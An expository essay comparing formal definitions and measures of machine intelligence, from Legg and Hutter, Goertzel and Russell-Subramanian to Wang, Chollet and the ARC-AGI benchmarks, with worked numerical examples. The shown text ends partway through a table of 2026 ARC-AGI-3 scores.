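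Legg and Hutter had already written in 2007 that people might not have much more universal intelligence than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input. Legg and Veness think the test is more likely at fault. They suspect that random patterns in a simple structure suit algorithms better than people, and they note that the test departs from the formula by not drawing its environments from all possible programs.

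The result does not show that people and Q-learning are equally intelligent in general. With nine states, the table is small and the program soon fills it in. In an environment as varied as a street, the program would hardly ever meet the same state twice, and a basic table gives it no way to apply what it learnt in one state to another. People can do that, and they have sight, language and knowledge of how objects behave, none of which helps in a game with nine abstract states. A test of such games leaves out most of what people are good at, so its scores are weak evidence of how the same subjects would compare in richer environments.

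That defence is awkward for universal intelligence, though, because the formula gives simple environments the most weight. If people have no advantage in simple abstract games, their superiority in complicated ones may add little to the total. An examiner could restore people's lead by choosing a reference machine on which worlds with space, objects and physics have short programs. But then whether a person is more intelligent than a small table of numbers would depend on that choice.

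## Achieving complex goals with limited and uncertain resources

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that universal intelligence ignores how much computation an agent uses, so two agents that behave identically get the same score even if one needs infinitely more computation to choose each action. In Legg and Hutter's model, the environment pauses until the agent acts, so slower agents are not penalised. Timed chess and emergency medicine, by contrast, limit how long an agent can take to decide.

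Several researchers have therefore tried to include resource use in the definition, though they disagree about how. Legg and Hutter think it should be left out.

### Goertzel's definition before 2010

Ben Goertzel's phrase "achieving complex goals in complex environments" grew out of a vaguer one. His book *Structure of Intelligence* (1993) starts from Winkless and Browning's definition of intelligence as "the ability to behave appropriately under unpredictable conditions". The requirement of unpredictability explains why chess programs seem unintelligent, since a chessboard is very predictable compared with a New York street, where a rat copes easily. The definition also needed a standard of appropriate behaviour. Goertzel rejected adaptation as that standard because cockroaches are probably better adapted to their surroundings than people are. He instead used a function A, which gives a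 number to each state of the system in each situation, and defined intelligence as "the ability to maximize A under unpredictable conditions".

Some choices of A make this trivial. If A is constant, every action is equally appropriate, so even a brick would count as perfectly intelligent. Goertzel brought in the complexity of goals to guard against such easy ones. He multiplied how well the system maximises A by how much computation it takes to maximise A, then took the highest product over all possible A. But the highest product can come from a single goal, so a system with one difficult ability could match a system with hundreds. The product also includes the difficulty of the goal but not the resources the system uses to pursue it. Goertzel conceded that he saw no way to estimate anything's intelligence by this definition.

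In *intelligence*, a later message to a mailing list, Goertzel (2002) preferred a definition that included variety, "the ability to achieve a variety of complex goals in complex environments". He remarked that exact notions of complexity tend to rest on "slippery things like Universal Turing Machines". In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2009) made the dependence on such a notion explicit by defining intelligence relative to an assumed measure of how simple goals and environments are. He wanted to avoid both excessive mathematical generality and excessive anthropomorphism.

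Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, based the formal version on the observation that people and practical AI systems combine some universality with some specialisation to particular environments and goals. Goertzel and Monroe, in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, expect the same mixture in any general intelligence with limited resources, because its structure will reflect the tasks it faced as it developed.

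### Three measures

The basic measure is pragmatic general intelligence. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, restates it in a form close to this:

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ(g, μ, T) · V(π, μ, g, T), summed over all environments μ, goals g and time intervals T

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent's policy |
| g | A goal, which is a function that turns the history so far into a reward |
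| ν(μ) | The weight of environment μ |
| γ(g, μ) | The weight of goal g in environment μ |
| τ(g, μ, T) | 1 if it makes sense to judge goal g in μ over an interval as long as T, otherwise 0 |
| V(π, μ, g, T) | The total reward the agent can expect during T while it pursues g |

The factor τ prevents a slow task such as gardening from being judged after ten minutes. Unlike Legg and Hutter, Goertzel separates goals from environments, and his agent receives its goal as an input instead of inferring it from rewards. He also allows any weights, whereas Legg and Hutter fix them at 2^(−K(μ)). The meaning of "complex" therefore depends on the choice of ν and γ.

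The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. In the previous section's example, a specialist earned the full reward in one complex environment, a generalist earned half the reward in each of two simple ones, and the generalist scored 80 times as much. Suppose each environment has one goal. If ν gives all three environments a weight of one third, the two agents tie at 0.33. If it gives 0.8 to the complex environment and 0.1 to each of the others, the specialist leads by 0.8 to 0.1. Legg and Hutter's choice of reference machine has the same kind of effect, but an examiner who uses Goertzel's measure has to state and defend the weights.

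Efficient pragmatic general intelligence adds the cost:

Π_eff(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ(g, μ, T) · V(π, μ, g, T) · η(Q) / Q

Here Q is the amount of resources the agent uses, with time, memory and energy combined into one positive number. The factor η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses exactly Q units while pursuing g in μ over T, and the sum now also runs over all values of Q. Goertzel needs a probability because an agent that makes random choices may use a different amount each time.

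The last of the three, intellectual breadth, measures how evenly an agent's ability is spread. Call each combination of environment, goal and interval a context, and let p be the share of the agent's efficient score that comes from a given context. Breadth is the entropy of these shares:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

An agent that gets its whole score from one context has a breadth of 0 bits. One that gets equal shares from four contexts has 2 bits, and one that gets equal shares from a thousand has about 10. Goertzel offers this measure as a rigorous way to tell general AI from narrow AI, and describes breadth as largely independent of ability. For example, an agent that scores 0.01 in every context has the same breadth as one that scores 0.9 in every context.

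Because the shares depend on the resources each job uses, an agent's breadth can fall when it becomes more efficient at one job, even though it can still do everything it could before. An agent that does four equally weighted jobs equally well, using the same resources for each, has a breadth of 2 bits. If it learns to do one of them just as well with a hundredth of the resources, and the other three don't change, that job now supplies 97 per cent of its score and its breadth falls to about 0.24 bits.

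### What division does to the ranking

Dividing by resources sounds reasonable until one tries it on agents of very different ability.

| Agent | Reward | Units used | Reward divided by units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 0.9 | 100 | 0.009 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Nearly useless | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The nearly useless agent scores eleven times as high as the capable one. These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. An agent that acts at random picks up a little reward in some environments and uses almost no resources on thinking, and the quotient grows without limit as resource use approaches zero. The blog post *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* proposes that nobody should assign a very high level of intelligence to something that couldn't build a wooden wagon, even if it had hands and wanted to. The random agent's high score violates this criterion. *What is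 Intelligence?* (Muehlhauser, 2013) informally gives the same quotient, "optimization power divided by resources used", so the problem isn't limited to Goertzel's formula.

The formula also gives agents higher scores for erratic resource use. Suppose two agents always earn a reward of 1. One uses 50.5 units every time, while the other uses either 1 or 100 with equal probability, which also averages 50.5. Goertzel's formula averages 1/Q, so the steady agent scores 0.020 and the erratic one scores 0.505, about 25 times as much. Yet over a thousand tasks, each would earn a total reward of 1,000 and use about 50,500 units. Dividing expected reward by expected resource use would remove this anomaly, but the nearly useless agent would still come first in the table.

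The formula treats reward and consumption as separate factors, so it also ignores which runs succeed. If two erratic agents each succeed half the time, one only when it spends 100 units and the other only when it spends 1, both score 0.25. But capping every run at 10 units would eliminate all of the first agent's successes and none of the second's.

Combining every resource into a single number causes a further problem, because the examiner has to decide how much memory is worth a second of time. A program that needs 10 seconds and 1 gigabyte ties with one that needs 1 second and 10 gigabytes if a gigabyte counts the same as a second. The first program has the lower total if a gigabyte counts for more, and the second does if it counts for less.

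Goertzel suggests an alternative that avoids both the division and the exchange rate. It treats time, memory and energy as separate quantities to minimise, alongside the goals to achieve, and looks for agents that are Pareto optimal across all of them. By this standard, none of the three agents in the table beats another, since each one that achieves more also uses more resources. A fourth agent that achieved 0.4 with 20 units would lose to the middling agent, which achieves more with fewer. The nearly useless agent no longer ranks first, but no other agent in the table beats it, and each resource added to the list makes it harder for one agent to beat another. That may not trouble Goertzel, who has come to think that no single number captures intelligence.

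*Living Together* (2017) makes a claim that needs only this weaker kind of comparison. If two agents have the same goal and information, and both achieve the goal, the one that uses fewer resources could be judged more intelligent. Its example is a ball that somebody has kicked over a fence. Climbing over may seem to be the way to get it back that uses the least energy, but an angry neighbour could make it take more energy in the long run. So even a comparison between equally successful agents depends on how far ahead the examiner measures resource use.

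### Four ways to be short of resources

"Limited resources" can refer to at least four conditions, which call for different abilities.

| Condition | Example | What the agent must cope with |
|---|---|---|
| Known limit | A one-hour examination | Choosing a method that fits |
| Uncertain consumption | A drive on one tank of petrol through unknown traffic | Not knowing what a method will cost |
| Uncertain budget | A conversation that a phone call may interrupt | Not knowing when it will have to stop |
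| Resources that never suffice | A person's whole working life | More demands than it can ever meet, many of them unforeseen |

Goertzel's η describes uncertain consumption, but his formula sets no cap on Q. Although every unit consumed counts against the agent, it never runs out. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* discusses an agent with a fixed, known allowance of computation for each action. It also suggests replacing Legg and Hutter's weights with Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, which gives more weight to environments that a computer can run quickly but does not penalize an agent for its own computation.

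Uncertainty about the budget can change which of two methods is better. Suppose method A scores 0.9 if it gets at least 100 units and nothing otherwise, while method B scores 0.5 after 10 units and improves to 0.8 after 200. If the agent is certain to have 200 units, A is better. If it is equally likely to have 10 units or 200, A averages 0.45 and B averages 0.65. A is the better choice only if the probability of getting 200 units is above five sixths. An examiner who knows only how the methods perform with ample resources therefore can't tell which is better for an agent that might have to stop early.

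B resembles what computer scientists call an anytime algorithm, one that has an answer ready almost from the start and improves it for as long as it runs. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy used the term in 1988, a year after Eric Horvitz described similar "flexible" algorithms. The standard example is a chess program that searches one move ahead, then two, then three, and keeps the best move found so far, so it has a move to play whenever the search is stopped.

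An agent can do better by combining the two methods than by using either alone. If it spends its first 10 units on B and then switches to A, it scores 0.5 when it gets 10 units and 0.9 when it gets 200, an average of 0.7. Finding the best such combination is itself an optimisation problem, which can be solved exactly in some cases.

### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian asked what the best possible behaviour is when thinking takes time. The classical answer is perfect rationality, which means always taking the action with the highest expected value. No real machine can do this outside trivial environments, because the situation changes before it finishes calculating. AI researchers had often settled for programs that would eventually find the right action. Russell and Subramanian remark that a chess program can meet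 that standard and still lose on time under tournament rules, because it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose a move.

They replace the best action with the best program. A machine M can run some set of programs, L(M). Let **E** be a set of environments, each with a probability, and let V(l, M, **E**) be the expected value of what happens when M runs program l in them. A bounded-optimal agent is one whose program is

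l* = the program l in L(M) with the highest V(l, M, **E**)

While a program is still thinking, the machine does nothing or repeats its last action, and the environment carries on. Slow thinking therefore lowers V by itself, so V does not need to be divided by anything to account for it. A best program always exists because a finite machine can run only finitely many programs. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 2²⁶ bits and so can hold 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs. At least one of them must have the best expected result in tournament chess, though Russell and Subramanian do not identify it.

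Researchers can identify the best program for simpler problems. Suppose an agent has several procedures for choosing an action, each with a running time t and a quality q, the expected value of the action it recommends. If the agent knows its deadline, it should run the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each unit of time has a fixed cost c, as when a taxi is waiting, it should run the procedure with the highest q − ct. If it knows only the probability of each possible deadline, it may do best to run several procedures, from lowest to highest quality, and use the best result it has when time runs out.

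They illustrate this with three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is certain to come at 10 seconds, the 7-second procedure is best, with a quality of 0.7. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in those 10 seconds, that procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so its average quality is 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one gives an answer of quality 0.2 after 2 seconds and one of quality 0.5 after 7 seconds, for an average of 0.25.

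Subtracting a penalty for resource use also works better than dividing by resource use on the three agents from the earlier table. With a penalty of 0.001 per unit of resources, the capable agent scores 0.8, the middling one 0.49 and the nearly useless one about 0.01. At 0.01 per unit, the capable agent's score falls below zero and the middling one leads with 0.4. The nearly useless agent comes first only if the penalty exceeds about 0.05 per unit, when the other two score close to zero or below. However, the examiner has to choose the penalty, and that choice determines which agent ranks first.

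Russell and Subramanian tested their method on a simulated mail sorter, which reads the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives. The sorter had 40 neural networks available, and the slower ones were more accurate. They compared the best sequence of networks with the best single network. At about six letters a minute, the rate at which both did best, the sequence did about 7 per cent better on the same hardware. The sequence's advantage grew as the arrival times became more irregular, because it nearly always had some answer ready.

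They also show that an agent that knows nothing about its deadline can make up for this by running on a machine four times as fast, provided that its designer already has a good program for each deadline. The agent runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, one after another. For any time t, one of these programs has a deadline of at least t and less than 2t, and the whole series up to the end of that program takes less than 4t. On a machine four times as fast, the agent therefore has an answer by time t that is at least as good as the one a program designed for that deadline would give at the original speed.

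That proviso limits the use of bounded optimality as a definition of intelligence. The designer has to know the environments, their probabilities and what counts as success. The definition then identifies the best program for a given machine, but it doesn't determine which of two machines is more intelligent. Even a pocket calculator is bounded-optimal if it runs the best program possible for its hardware. To rank agents, an examiner can compare their values of V, but must first specify the environments and deadlines.

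In the main part of Russell and Subramanian's analysis, the agent's procedures don't change, and when they do consider learning, it takes place outside the agent. They recognise that an agent that learns for itself may have no stable best program. If the program is too small for its environment, it will have to adapt to whatever is coming next and rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete. Pei Wang thinks every intelligent system is in this position.

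### Wang's definition and Xu's restatement

Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (Xu and Ren, 2022) explains this insufficiency in three parts. The system is finite, so it has too little memory to store everything it meets and too little time to process it all. It works in real time, so several tasks may arrive at once and one may interrupt another. It is also open, meaning that nobody specified the content of its tasks before building it. Adapting means using past experience to predict what will happen and dividing limited resources among unlimited demands.

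In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang distinguishes insufficient resources from merely limited ones. Every computer has limited resources, but they are usually sufficient for the goals it attempts, and it attempts no others. When a disk is full, the user has to decide what to delete. If an algorithm needs 3 seconds, the user gets no result after 2 and no better result by waiting another 4. Wang acknowledges that some systems deal with part of the problem, including anytime algorithms, which can be stopped whenever the environment requires, and systems that forget old data to save memory or can revise their conclusions when new evidence arrives. He objects that such systems handle one kind of scarcity as if everything else were plentiful. He thinks the shortages are aspects of one problem, and that solving them separately will not produce a system that can handle them together.

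In the earlier example, an agent that knows it will get either 10 units or 200 can work out in advance that it should start with B and switch to A. But the kind of agent Wang describes doesn't know what its tasks will be, so it doesn't know which methods it will need, and planning leaves it less time for other things.

Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, restates the idea in milder terms, defining intelligence as the capability to adapt to an environment with limited computational resources, and general intelligence as the same capability in an open environment. An environment is open if it can change fundamentally, so that regularities the system has learnt may no longer hold, and if the problems that can arise have no clear boundary. Because limited resources are bound to be insufficient in an open environment, Xu regards this definition of general intelligence as almost equivalent to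 Wang's. The milder wording has the advantage that ordinary machine learning still counts as intelligence, though not as general intelligence.

Xu adds that a general intelligence must satisfy "certain principles", but does not specify them. Researchers who think that reasoning or real-time operation is essential can include it as one of the principles. This makes the definition easy to agree with, but it shifts much of the disagreement to the question of which principles to include.

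This leaves a strict learning definition. Xu takes it as an axiom that a system that can't learn is not intelligent. A calculator has no intelligence, nor does a program that solves hard problems by trying every possibility, but a microbe that can learn has some. A typical machine learning system is intelligent during training but not in use afterwards. The expert from the first section has no intelligence because it can no longer learn. The novice is intelligent, however slowly it learns, because the definition sets a condition for intelligence but doesn't measure how much a system has.

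Xu and Ren do propose a score. They worry that developers who have seen a test problem can solve it themselves and build the answer into the agent. They would therefore test agents in an artificial world with randomly generated laws, some of which keep changing. In each problem, the agent would have to bring that world from its present state to a target state. It would score higher the fewer observations and the less time it needed, and the examiner would adjust the score for the memory and computation it used. Changes in the score over time would show how fast the agent adapts, how well it performs once it has adapted, and how much it loses when the laws change. Xu and Ren describe only a design, and leave the formalisation and implementation for later. If the adjustment divides the score by the memory and computation used, a nearly useless agent could get the highest score here too, by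 using very little of either.

### Whether scarcity belongs in the definition

Legg and Hutter consider resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong", and according to Wang they count his definition among the wrong ones. They argue that if limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, as seems likely, then every agent has them and a definition need not mention them. If the limits are avoidable, somebody might one day discover a vastly more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to say that the machines built on it were not intelligent. They add that people do not normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the human because its brain was smaller.

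The rat example is a good argument against Goertzel's division. A rat's brain weighs about 2 grams and a human brain about 1,400, so if brain weight were the resource, the rat in the example would be 700 times as intelligent as the human. The example also counts against the milder rule in *Living Together*, which would use the smaller brain as a tie-breaker and rank the rat slightly ahead, though people who like that rule have a different intuition about the rat. It doesn't count against Wang's definition, which requires a system to cope with scarce resources, as both the rat and the human do, but gives no credit for using fewer of them.

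A definition of intelligence would not need to mention scarcity if it covered only real agents, since they all have limited resources. But Legg and Hutter's formula assigns a score to every possible policy, and the top score goes to AIXI, which no computer can run. Wang objects to treating AIXI as an ideal that practical systems should approximate. He accepts that every theory idealises, but thinks that a theory without scarcity leaves out a defining feature of intelligence.

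Legg and Hutter could reply by borrowing from Russell and Subramanian. An examiner can keep a clock running during the test, so that the environment moves on at every tick and "no answer yet" counts as an action. The limits of a real machine would then show in its behaviour, and a slow machine would earn less reward even though the definition doesn't mention resources. This seems a fair defence of the word "superfluous", but the same program would get different scores on a slow computer and a fast one, so the score would describe the program and the machine together. The examiner would also have to decide how long a tick lasts.

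The other half of their argument, about the vastly more powerful computer, is weaker against Wang than it looks. He requires only that a system be able to work when resources are scarce, so a machine with enormous resources can qualify if it would still cope with tasks that exceeded them. AIXI fails because it has no way to choose what to leave out. Wang also accepts that, as a consequence of his view, solving a problem takes only computation and no intelligence once a computer has enough knowledge and resources for it. Many people will find this strange. AI researchers often complain that people stop calling a task intelligent as soon as a machine can do it, and Wang thinks those people are right.

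Wang's most important premise is that a system with limited resources does not necessarily come to resemble one with unlimited resources as its resources grow. If so, AIXI may be a poor guide to any machine that people can build, however large. AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on the length and running time of the programs it considers, lends the claim some support. Although its limits are known, it uses its resources as if they were plentiful, searching all the programs within those limits at every step. Goertzel calls it completely unrealistic to compute. With a maximum length of only 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ programs to try before each action.

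Russell and Subramanian are more hopeful that designs can carry over from one machine to another. They speculate that good designs will stay much the same across a reasonable range of machine speeds, unless the machine is so small that every change matters or so powerful that it can compute the ideal action. Like Wang, they don't prove their claim. Even if they are right, the claim doesn't cover AIXI, which lies beyond the upper extreme.

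## Efficiency at learning new skills

Under Xu's definition, a system that can't learn has no intelligence, but the definition gives no way to compare two systems that can. François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed a measure for this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He first argues that skill at a task shows little about intelligence, because developers can produce skill by writing the necessary knowledge into a system, as chess programmers do, or by training it on so much data that it rarely meets anything unfamiliar. ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet later co-founded to run tests of this idea, warns that both methods hide how well the system itself can generalise.

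In the extreme case, a developer with unlimited data could store the right response to every chess position in a table. The table would play perfectly, but like Deep Blue, it would be useless once the rules changed. Chollet therefore measures how much skill a system gains relative to what it knew at the start, what it experienced while learning, and how far the task went beyond that experience.

### Chollet's formula

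In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system is

I = average over all tasks T in the scope of [ w · θ · Σ p(C) · G / (P + E) ]

where the sum runs over every curriculum C that brings the system up to the required level of skill.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Scope | The set of tasks over which the examiner measures intelligence |
| θ | The level of skill that counts as success at task T |
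| w | The value that the examiner places on success at T |
| C | A curriculum: the series of situations and feedback that the system meets while learning |
| p(C) | The probability of that curriculum |
| G | Generalisation difficulty: how much of the solution the training leaves out |
| P | Priors: how much of the solution the system has at the start |
| E | Experience: how much information about the solution the system receives while learning |

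The last three terms are all fractions of the length of the solution. Let S be the shortest program that does the task at level θ, and K(S) its length in bits. Let K(S | X) be the length of the shortest program that produces S when it can consult X. Then

P = [K(S) − K(S | the system at the start)] / K(S)

P ranges from 0, for a system that starts with nothing relevant, to 1, for a system that starts with the complete solution. Irrelevant knowledge does not affect P, so an encyclopedia of botany would not count against a system learning chess.

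The examiner measures experience, E, in the same way. At each step, the examiner finds the difference between how much of the solution the system still lacks and how much it would lack if it made full use of the new data. E is the sum of these differences, so it counts the information in the data whether or not the system absorbs it. If the system misses something and the same information appears again later, E counts it again.

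Generalisation difficulty, G, is the fraction of a task's solution that is still missing given both the system's initial knowledge and the shortest program that would perform well enough in training. If the training covers everything that can come up later, G is 0, so the system gets no credit for the task however well it performs.

Goertzel's efficient pragmatic general intelligence also divides by the resources a system uses, so it gives very high scores to nearly useless agents that use almost none. Chollet's formula largely avoids this because it counts only the curricula that bring a system to θ. A system that learns nothing scores zero, however little data it uses.

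### Ten examples or a million

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same task, one after ten examples and the other after a million. The solution is 1,000 bits long and each system starts with 100 bits of it, so P is 0.1 for both. Half of the solution goes beyond the training, so G is 0.5, and w and θ are both 1.

Each of the quick system's ten examples contains about 40 bits that the system doesn't yet have, for a total of 400 bits, so E is 0.4. The slow system takes in so little that each of its million examples still contains about 4 bits it lacks, for a total of 4 million bits, so E is 4,000.

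| System | P | E | G | Score, G / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 4,000 | 0.5 | 0.000125 |
| Solution written in by programmers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quick learner with earlier practice on similar tasks | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

The quick learner scores 8,000 times as much as the slow one. In practice the gap would probably be wider, because the slow system would meet fewer surprises after a million examples, which would lower its G. The third system performs just as well but scores zero. The expert from the first section would also score zero if its makers had coded its thousand skills by hand.

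The fourth system also learns from ten examples, but its developers have already trained it on many similar tasks, so it starts with 800 of the 1,000 bits. Its score is about a ninth of the first system's. An examiner who counted only examples would give the two the same score, so an examiner using this definition has to know what a system learnt before the test.

### Uncomputable terms and a chosen scope

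P, E and G all depend on Kolmogorov complexity, so no program can compute them in general. Chollet uses the formula to derive guidelines for designing tests, much as Legg and Hutter use theirs as an ideal for tests to approximate. But P is hard even to estimate, because nobody knows how many bits of the solution to an unfamiliar puzzle are already present in a person's brain, or in a neural network trained on much of the internet.

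It's also unclear when learning starts. A language model's training is part of P if the system is the trained model, and part of E if the system is the whole process that produced it. Both terms are in the denominator, so the training counts against the system either way, but a test that begins with the first puzzle measures neither. *PotARCin* (2026), which tests whether AI models can reuse the rules they infer, limits Chollet's notion to a single puzzle. The examples are the experience, the rule is the skill, and the model's earlier training isn't measured.

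The examiner has to choose the scope, the weights and the level of skill, θ, and each choice can change the ranking. Suppose one system quickly becomes competent at a task and then stops improving, while another learns slowly and ends up excellent. The first ranks higher if θ is set at competence, but scores zero if θ is set at excellence, because it never reaches that level.

In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, one speaker accepts that efficiency in acquiring skills is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to it. The other asks what kind of efficiency Chollet means. His formula measures efficiency in using information, so a system that learns from ten examples using the output of a power station scores as well as one that does so using only enough power for a light bulb.

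Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence needs a definite scope because of the no-free-lunch theorem. He chooses tasks that matter to humans because he thinks this is the only scope people can currently assess in a meaningful way. He also thinks comparisons are fair only between systems with similar priors, and humans are the best-studied example of a system that learns a wide range of tasks. He therefore proposes tests that need only the knowledge people seem to be born with. He accepts that human intelligence is therefore itself general only "in a limited sense".

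### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they reject both the word "general" and the human standard. They define Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as intelligence "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" that can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human domain. They measure it by how quickly an agent acquires new skills. They accept that human performance is a useful reference early in development, but point out that machines can surpass people without imitating them, for example by playing against themselves millions of times. They also regard humans as specialised, so they see no reason for the best machines to be good at the same things as people.

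Ranking systems by learning speed can give the opposite order to ranking them by Chollet's efficiency. If the learner in the example that needs a million examples gets through them in a minute, and the one that needs ten takes an hour, the first adapts 60 times as fast. Self-play is a good way to raise SAI because a computer can play a million games overnight, but in Chollet's formula those games count as experience, which lowers the system's efficiency score.

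If a test measures only how fast a system adapts, developers can also get a high score by building in skills beforehand. The expert from the first section needs no time to "adapt" to any of its thousand jobs. Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that they mean adaptation to new tasks, but then an examiner has to establish which tasks are new to a system, and that requires knowing its priors.

Goldfeder and colleagues also present a table of seven rival definitions that highlights one failing for each, though they say some have several. They judge four to be inconsistent because these claim generality but are limited to humans or to some subset of tasks. They include Chollet's among the four because of his admission about human intelligence. They call two infeasible, including Legg and Hutter's, because no system with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment. They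 say the last, OpenAI's definition of AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, cannot be assessed because the list of tasks to check keeps growing. The same phrase appears among the four inconsistent definitions, where they credit it to a different paper.

Some of these verdicts are harsh. Legg and Hutter's formula can rank weak systems even if no system can ever get a high score. Their weights also favour simple environments, so the no-free-lunch theorem, which is about problems that all count equally, does not apply. The objection to Chollet is mostly about a word, since he states the scope of his measure. SAI has the same weakness criticised in OpenAI's definition, because showing that a system can adapt to exceed humans at any human task means checking an equally long list of tasks.

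The definition of SAI leaves the word "utility" undefined. Goldfeder and colleagues use the word to exclude the infinitely many useless tasks outside the human domain, and they mention economic value and societal agreement as possible standards. They consider the choice of standard largely separate from their argument, but a ranking of systems can depend on it. Suppose one system quickly learns to predict the shapes of proteins and another quickly learns to navigate by echoes. The first ranks higher if utility means sales to drug companies, but the second may rank higher if it means what blind people would choose.

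### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

With his 2019 paper, Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 by 30 cells. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the pairs might show hollow rectangles whose insides turn yellow, and the new grid might contain two rectangles of different sizes and a line that encloses nothing.

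This format is meant to control the formula's terms without computing them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that every task has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help, and that the few examples keep experience small and roughly equal for everyone. The tasks rely only on "core knowledge", basic notions such as objects and simple geometry, which keeps the necessary priors small. ARC-AGI-2, which followed in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids, with rules that have several steps or depend on context.

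*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of ARC as "easy for humans, hard for AI" by design. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, more than 400 untrained people tried ARC-AGI-2 to ensure that people could solve every task, and the average task takes a person about 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds in ARC-AGI-2.

AI systems made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 for years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the hidden tasks by trying combinations of hand-written operations. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, results stayed below 20 per cent until 2024. In that year's competition, systems that kept training while working on each task reached 53.5 per cent. Models that reason at length before answering then brought ARC-AGI-1 close to saturation, according to *PotARCin*. The best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025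 scored 24 per cent, but by the spring of 2026 ddxgz described that test as almost saturated too, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*.

The foundation doubts that all of this progress was efficient learning. A program can check answers to these puzzles, so a developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, and train on the correct solutions, millions of times over. Like the fourth system in the table of learners, the model would then have already practised tasks similar to the hidden ones. The foundation's evidence comes from testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. This strongly suggests that the model had trained on a good deal of ARC material, but it doesn't show how much of its score depended on that.

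### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a player

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions and must find out what the controls do, what counts as winning, and how to win. The controls are up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter.

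The design has a practical counterpart to most terms of Chollet's formula.

| Term | Treatment in ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Scope | 135 games: 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private |
| Required skill | Completing a level |
| Curriculum | A fixed series of levels that build on one another |
| Experience | The number of actions on first contact with the game |
| Priors | Limited by design to core knowledge, without words, numbers or familiar symbols; not measured |
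| Generalisation difficulty | Private games differ from public ones; designers reject games that are too alike |

The similarity check uses program length, as Kolmogorov complexity does. The designers consider two games too similar if one program can solve both and is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

To see how people perform, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and it could qualify only if at least two completed every level. The claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person solved them all.

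For each level, the score compares the number of actions the AI took, a, with a human baseline, h:

Level score = (h / a)²

The foundation squares the ratio of baseline actions to the AI's actions, so that a system that completes a level by trial and error scores very little. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25 per cent for that level, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. The paper caps the score for beating the baseline at 115 per cent of a level, but its printed formula caps the ratio before squaring, which would allow 132 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes a fifteenth of the score and the fifth a third. An agent that matches the baseline on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on level 3 and never completes level 4 scores (1 + 2 + 0.75) / 15, or 25 per cent.

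When the test was released, the baseline was the number of actions taken by the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The April revision of the foundation's paper uses roughly the median number of actions among players who completed the level, excluding those who gave up. This baseline is easier to match.

The score counts only actions that can change the game. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, it doesn't count computation or thinking time, so an agent could simulate a billion futures between two key presses without losing a point. The foundation chose actions over other resources, such as time, computation and risk, because it wanted one number that it could count in the same way for a person and a machine.

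### From under 1 per cent to 99.9

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that the best system in a preview competition in summer 2025 scored 12.58 per cent. That system was a small neural network that learnt which actions would change the screen and then explored as much as it could. The leading language models did far worse on the full test in March 2026. After the spring releases, ddxgz relayed scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, but scores then rose quickly.

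| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
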